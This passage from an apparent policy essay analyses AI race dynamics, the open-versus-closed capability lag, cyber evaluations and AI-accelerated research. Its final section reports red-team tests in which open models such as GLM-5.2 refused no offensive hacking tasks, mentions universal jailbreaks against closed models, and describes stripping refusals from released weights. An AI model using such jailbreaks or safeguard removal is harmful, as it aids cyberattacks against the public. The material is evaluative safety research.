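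Bostrom recommends a similar approach, which he calls differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. But he doubts this is enough where protection is much harder than destruction, or where destruction has a permanent advantage.

Partial progress on defence could make relations between states worse for a while. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies are then enough to deter attack. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be short and small. An intermediate advantage is worst, because the states pay for large armies to deter each other and any war that breaks out is large. Rivals that start where attack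 has a large advantage may have to pass through this intermediate stage before they reach a safer one.

Buterin finds the objection about timing most compelling. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be too little time to build all these defences, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. He first proposes legal liability, mainly for users but also for those who build AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. But liability wouldn't cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

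If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would cover every device or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country and spare another.

The lock would be an entrenched rule, built into the hardware before anyone needs it. Even a strong advocate of diffusion therefore relies on a check adopted in advance. The lock should last longer than a company charter, because a chief executive can't remove it from millions of chips by calling a board meeting. However, a leader able to manufacture chips without the lock could still get around it.

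### Why more competitors can mean less safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
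- The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

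*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Both additional teams and additional enmity reduce safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
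|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the risk here because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to drop its precautions. When everybody's capability is visible, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 20% if the lead is 0.8 and 80% if it is 0.2.

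In this model, the capability gap gives the leader room to be careful about safety. A government that narrows the gap to stop the leader from overpowering everyone else also reduces that room. This may be the hardest problem for the diffusion strategy, because it arises even if every team is responsible and nobody misuses AI.

More teams can reduce the risk, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

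The model leaves out the danger that prompted the diffusion strategy. A safe AI counts as a success for its owner whatever the owner then does with it, so a winner who becomes a dictator appears only as enmity (*e*) among the losers. But this suggests that entrenchment could help by reducing enmity. Teams have more reason to fear a rival's victory if they expect the winner to dominate them, so credible limits on the winner would lower *e*. In a five-team race where everyone knows everyone's capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67% to 45%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

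### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Some argue that states must race anyway, because the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, will dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply by revising the payoffs for two states one step at a time. Each state can race or hold back:

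| Version of the game | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last is a stag hunt, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

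They lower the payoff for a mutual race because it increases several dangers, including loss of control over AI, misuse and preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research and legislation, and makes it harder to stop when tests show that a system is dangerous. They lower the payoff for racing alone because a small lead may not be decisive. They suggest that AI fifteen levels ahead of a rival's might overpower it, but AI one level ahead might not. Followers can also distil the leader's models, steal them or sabotage the leader's work.

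These two changes aren't enough to make holding back attractive, because in the third version racing is still better if the other state races and no worse if it doesn't. The conclusion therefore depends on the last change, which assumes that states can reach agreements on safety, verify them and punish violations. Those are checks adopted in advance, so the commitment problem applies to them too.

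With the final payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. A state that is 80% sure its only rival will hold back should hold back too. But if it faces five rivals, is 80% sure of each independently, and gains from restraint only when all of them hold back, the chance that they all do is 33%, just under the threshold. Spreading development can therefore start a race that nobody wants. Giving auditors or customers access to existing models doesn't have this effect, because they aren't building new ones.

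The doubt about small leads also weakens part of the case for diffusion. If a developer six months ahead can't overpower anyone, governments have less reason to make great sacrifices to close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that automated AI research could produce a large lead, but argue that such research would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

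### One Western project or several

A government could end the race among its own companies by merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether that would be wise. Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote it, call it a rough research note.

They expect only a modest benefit from ending competition between Western companies. Regulation could also restrain that competition, and rivalry sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies examine one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. A merger could either ease or intensify competition with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, much as a larger Δ increases safety in the race model. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. Politicians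 who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best model. It would probably also be closer to the government, since one president can give more attention to one project than to several. The government could require the project to let many companies sell its models, or forbid it from lobbying and buying media companies, but a government can reverse such policies. Forethought considers competition more robust, because a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals.

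The best argument for merging projects is security. A thief who wants a frontier model needs to break into only one project, and can choose the one with the weakest protection. If three projects each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below that. It would have more money for security and closer government protection, but Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think the American government could secure several projects well enough, but they list this first among the ways they might be wrong.

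Current security may be so weak that a determined state could steal model weights from one project as easily as from three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 withstands the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Forethought thinks merging projects would probably do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China. Theft also spreads capability to fewer people than publication does, because a state that steals a model has strong reasons to keep it secret. The theft adds a rival at the frontier, but terrorists don't get the model unless it leaks again.

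Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging projects is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they stress that the overall effect is very unclear. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher estimate of that risk, or of the risk that world-ending weapons spread, could reverse their conclusion.

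One of their suggestions would limit the gap directly by requiring the leading project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Only a handful of developers would receive the weights, so the risk of misuse would grow much less than if the leader published them. But the followers would be closer behind, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the leader less reason to be careful.

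### Whom withholding delays

Refusing to publish a model prevents misuse only if it delays the people who would misuse it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can choose between four policies:

- keep the model under controlled access
- give it to selected defenders first, and publish the weights later
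- publish the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove
- publish the weights at once with minimal restrictions.

When access to a model is restricted, sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling the model or using a comparable foreign one. Defenders, including the many people who maintain open-source software, often lack those options. Opportunists misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

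While the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S per year and defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 mean average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 for defenders. If people discount the future at a rate ρ, each group can expect

λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]

discounted years with a substitute. This increases with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D.

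Publication helps those who would otherwise have no substitute for the model. After one year at these rates, that would be 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, immediate publication adds more to the defenders' capability at that point. But opportunists have hardly any substitutes, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Withholding can therefore be the better policy even when Commey's condition holds.

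The comparison can also reverse in other ways. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year. If adversaries find them at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, publication still adds slightly more to adversaries when the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence.

Giving defenders a head start sounds like a sensible compromise, but it works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *r* and the head start lasts *T* years, the probability of success is

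*r*/(*r* + λ_S) × [1 − exp(−(*r* + λ_S)*T*)].

With Commey's main values, *r* = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, at *r* = 0.5 and λ_S = 4, the same head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and lengthening it barely helps. Controlled access for trusted institutions protects the public only if those institutions act quickly.

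Commey also ranked the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about misuse, defence and the costs of release. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These figures aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed. Controlled access came first in 8% of cases with a narrower range of assumptions, and in 32% with a wider one. Its share also rose with the assumed severity of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the severity range to 38% in the highest.

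In this model, Commey gives little attention to the possibility that someone uses the withheld AI to gain political power. Commey combines political capture with other failures of a controlled system, such as a break-in at the provider, into a single cost, and sets it to zero in the main example. Controlled access wins 26% of cases when that cost is in the lowest quarter of its range and 13% when it is in the highest quarter.

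Nobody has measured how much harm spreading AI capability does, or how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but that lag doesn't show when attackers or defenders can use a capability. A state may steal a model months before anyone publishes an equivalent, and a small hospital may still be unable to run the published version.

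## Measurements: how large the gap is now

On most tests, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models of three to seven months earlier. The leading American companies' models are usually closer to one another than that. These figures cover only models that outsiders can use, so they leave out the gap that would matter most in a seizure of power, between a company's unreleased model and what everyone else can use.

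### Looking back for a matching score

Researchers measure how far an open model lags by finding the date when a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

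A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when somebody releases a better open model. Figures taken on release days therefore make open models look closer than they usually are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when no closed model was clearly ahead of it. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

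The measured gap depends heavily on what counts as "clearly ahead". Epoch combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index, and recalculates it many times from random samples of those results. Under Epoch's generous rule, an open model has caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If an open model has to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rises to six months.

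Epoch also measured the gap in index points and found an average of 8 (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This is closer to the stricter estimate of six months and suggests that the four-month estimate is somewhat low.

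In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and the gap at about 7 points. The change since then is small, and the two averages cover periods of very different lengths.

### Whether open models are catching up

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks a single index is the wrong way to measure the gap, because each benchmark is informative only until developers learn to do well on it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, instead divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. In every era, a closed model jumps ahead, other developers work out how, and the gap closes. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that began the reasoning era in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues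 conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

SemiAnalysis's results depend heavily on its choice of tests and starting models. If it had started the current era with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on its tests, the catch-up time would have been six months. The result for the reasoning era depends even more on these choices. Raschka puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. On the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 was still 12 points short of o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May. The measured lag between the two companies' reasoning models can therefore be four months or more than eight.

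Three eras are also too few to establish a trend. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the main Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He had little confidence in this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was three months behind on Raschka's closely related measure.

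### Cyber skills

General indexes say little about any particular dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published a comparison of hacking skills in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways:

- **Narrow tasks.** The models attempted 70 tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.
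- **A simulated attack.** The models had to break through a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

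AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the simulated attack less than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or long-range planning. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

The open models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched:

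| Closed model and open model | Cost of one simulated attack | Cost per narrow task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

These estimates use the developers' advertised prices. The saving lets attackers make many more attempts for the same money, but it also lets a hospital run many more checks on its own systems.

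The July results compare open models with closed ones from February or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

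GLM-5.3 followed within about two months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it where the closed frontier had been in spring. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 had scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. By October the best closed models were at 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

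Anthropic described the same model as closer to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete attacks on its own, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months before. The two assessments are compatible, because an open model may be able to carry out the same type of attack as a frontier model well before it can do so as reliably or against equally difficult targets. Anyone preparing defences should probably plan around the date when open models can first carry out such attacks.

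### Countries and companies

China's lag behind the United States is a separate measurement from the gap between open and closed models, because developers in both countries make both kinds. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Chinese models trailed the frontier by more than open models did, partly because the American company Meta published several of the strongest open models of 2023 and 2024.

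Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models, so the lag of open models and the lag of Chinese models have moved closer together. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. China as a whole was at most that far behind, since a better closed Chinese model would only shorten the lag. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American agency that needed a model it could run privately and refused to use a Chinese one would therefore have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

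The gap between rival developers matters at least as much for the diffusion strategy. Mantell and Stewart reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's general index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. At 14 points a year, a 3-point gap is about two and a half months of progress.

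At least three companies have comparable public models, so none of them could currently rely on a better public model to overpower the other two. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger comes from one company's chief executive, but less so if it comes from the American government, which could put pressure on all three. In that case, how far foreign developers lag behind matters more.

### From months to capability

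Index points don't show how many times more capable one model is than another, because the scale has no meaningful zero. A model that scores 160 isn't 94% as capable as one that scores 171. A measure in hours works better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a large set of tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

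METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had already reported growth this fast early in the year, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for the type of training responsible for the growth. The November figures show no sign of a slowdown yet.

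The formula given earlier, 2^(*L*/*d*), turns a lag of *L* months into a ratio when capability doubles every *d* months. The last column shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast again:

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14.8 |

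A four-month lag used to mean that the leader could handle tasks about one and a half times as long as the follower could, but now the leader can handle tasks more than twice as long. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a follower four months behind would be at about 12 or 13 hours.

This calculation applies a lag measured on one set of tests to results from another. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, avoided this problem in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by calculating the lag from METR's own data. Mozilla got a lag of 4.4 months, close to Epoch's figure, and converted it to a ratio of 1.74 using a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

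Mozilla also found that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both trends had continued, open models would have caught up after about eleven months. But METR later estimated that the frontier's time horizons were doubling slightly faster than Mozilla's rate for open models. At those rates, open models would never catch up.

Even a reliable ratio of task lengths doesn't show how much more powerful the leader is. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. A follower may be able to split a long task into shorter ones and get the same result, which would make the leader's advantage small. In other cases, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the weaker model may fail completely, so a factor of two in task length could decide the outcome.

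### What the public figures miss

Companies use their models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. For Anthropic, they estimate 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the public release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that the training ended in mid-February 2026. If an open model matched Fable 5 four months after its release, people inside Anthropic would have had that level of capability nearly eight months before anyone could download it. At the current doubling time, that lead is a factor of about 4.4, twice the ratio implied by the four-month public lag.

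Rival companies have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't tell whether the gap between those models is larger or smaller than the gap between the public ones. Epoch and Raschka both warn that their figures leave out unreleased models, and Epoch notes that companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. The company in the earlier example, with a finished model that only a dozen people can use, wouldn't appear in these measurements until it released something.

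Having the weights also does not mean being able to use them on a large scale. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Of the developers it surveyed, 27% named the cost of computing and infrastructure as an obstacle to using open models, while 17% named poor performance. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

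Computing power matters even more when AI systems work in large numbers. Two organisations with identical models aren't equals in a cyberattack or a research race if one has chips for a thousand agents and the other for a hundred thousand. None of the lag estimates include this difference. Governments that want to keep rivals comparable therefore have reason to look at who owns the data centres as well as whose models score highest.

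Benchmarks probably also overstate how capable open models are. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and Epoch says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, but the open ones struggled even with those. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, which few developers are likely to have prepared for. Staff at SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though an open model beats it on their own tests.

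There is also some error in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined attacker with the weights could spend months adapting a model to a single purpose.

Today's lag exists while leading companies sell their best models to almost anyone, which lets followers study those models and distil their outputs. Nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress depends on this. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that the simplest explanation for the Chinese developer Z.ai's results is that it is very good at its work, noting that it has been building this line of models since 2021. If that is right, followers would keep up reasonably well even after a leader stopped selling its best model. If their progress depends mostly on distillation,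 the lag would start growing once the leader stopped selling, which is also when the leader would become dangerous.

### Whether automated research will widen the gap

A leader could pull away if its AI systems did much of its research and its rivals' systems couldn't do the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that spending went as high as $23,000. Few rivals could afford to spend that much on every researcher.

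Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily make research faster, since people may still have to choose and interpret the experiments. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, using unusually deep access to the company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

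Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic treats a doubling of this sort as a threshold in its safety policy, and she thinks the company has already crossed it. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This implies that rivals could still learn a lot from the leader's methods, and that the leader is already trying to prevent it.

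METR's tests of public models give some reason to expect a slower takeoff. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgment, a company can't fully automate it by making its models better at coding.

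What acceleration does to the gap depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and capability doubles every seven months for both sides, so that the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.5. The leader then doubles its pace:

- If the follower's pace doesn't change, the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old speed over the next year, while the follower makes 12. At the end of the year the follower needs 16 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level, and the ratio has risen to 4.9. A researcher who looks back for a matching score would find a lag of only eight months, because the leader passed the follower's level eight months earlier.
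- If the follower doubles its pace as well, the ratio stays at 1.5, but the follower now needs only two months to reach the leader's current level.

If AI progress doubles in speed and the capability gap stays the same, the lag in time falls by half. A constant lag while progress accelerates is therefore a sign that the gap is growing.

The public data don't yet resemble the first case. If Anthropic had been moving at twice its rivals' speed since October 2025, open models that started three or four months behind would have been about nine months behind by December 2026, counting back to when Anthropic's models first reached the same score. Raschka's figure is three months. Followers have probably sped up too, which they can do as long as leading companies sell them capable coding agents. But if the lag was about three months in both late 2025 and late 2026, and progress was much faster in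 between, the gap in capability would still have widened somewhat. The two lag figures come from different indexes, so this comparison is only suggestive. Much of the acceleration may also have gone into models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The same problem could arise between countries. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, has studied whether one country could use AI to outgrow the rest of the world. A fixed lag gives the leader a fixed advantage only if growth is steady. If growth keeps speeding up, the leader's advantage grows even when the follower goes through the same stages a few months later.

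Suppose, for illustration, that output is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of months left before growth hits some physical limit. The leader's output is then 1 + *L*/*t* times that of a follower *L* months behind. With a four-month lag, the leader produces 1.2 times as much as the follower when 20 months remain, twice as much when four remain, and five times as much when one remains.

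No economy could follow this curve for long, because factories, power stations and chip plants take time to build. AI software can improve faster than these can be built, so a company or country might gain a large lead in software well before it could turn that lead into armies or industrial output. Until then, rivals who own chips, energy supplies or factories that the leader needs would still have bargaining power.

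## Experiments: misuse and safeguards in open-weight models

Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier can still help someone do harm. In 2026, researchers asked leading Chinese open models to attack software, and the models tried despite their developers' safeguards. The evidence on biology is less alarming. In a randomised trial, beginners with AI help completed a demanding laboratory procedure no more often than beginners who had only the internet. The most promising way to keep a model safe after its weights are released is to leave dangerous material out of its training data, but the best evidence for this comes from small models and from biology.

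### Kimi K3 on an exploit test

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills.

Their main test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw for an attack. The benchmark measures how far the model gets, from making the program crash to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the target. The testers also used the simulated company network from AISI's earlier comparison of open and closed models. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

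| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into a full takeover | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the best open model at hacking but far behind the frontier. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Retrying is harder on a real network, where a failed attempt can alert the staff. The simulated network had no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

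Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The table therefore compares abilities, and the public doesn't get the American models without safeguards. For someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, Kimi K3 could be the more useful tool for an attack, even though it scored less than half as much.

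The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few examples of such help in its training data. This is plausible, but a company that had put less effort into hacking would get the same pattern of scores. If the explanation is right, safeguards on closed models let general ability spread while holding back a dangerous skill, which is close to what supporters of diffusion would want.

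### Models that refuse nothing

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested the other Chinese model in the table, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

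SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields, which fits AISI's results on hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also puts the model's hacking skills close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, but finds it less reliable. In one set of multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.2 often got through the reconnaissance or an early break-in but completed none of the attacks.

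Refusals don't make closed models safe either. Some prompts, known as universal jailbreaks, get past a model's safeguards on many requests. When the nonprofit FAR.AI tested two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered hundreds of such prompts. But a company that runs its own model can fix a weakness once somebody reports it and ban a customer who exploits it. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, can do either only on its own hosted service.

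GLM-5.2 had a refusal rate of zero, but even if it had refused every dangerous request, a skilled user with the weights could probably have removed the refusals and published the altered version for people without the skill to do it themselves. A refusal test on an open model therefore mainly shows how the model will respond before someone publishes an altered version, and how it will respond afterward to people who never look for one.

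### The worst version a skilled team can make

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after modifying it. Testing the model as released gives only a lower limit on that. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives only such a lower limit, because the testers used the model as Moonshot supplied it.

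*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI ran in 2025, before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers played the part of an attacker with a leading laboratory's skills. They trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing open and closed models.

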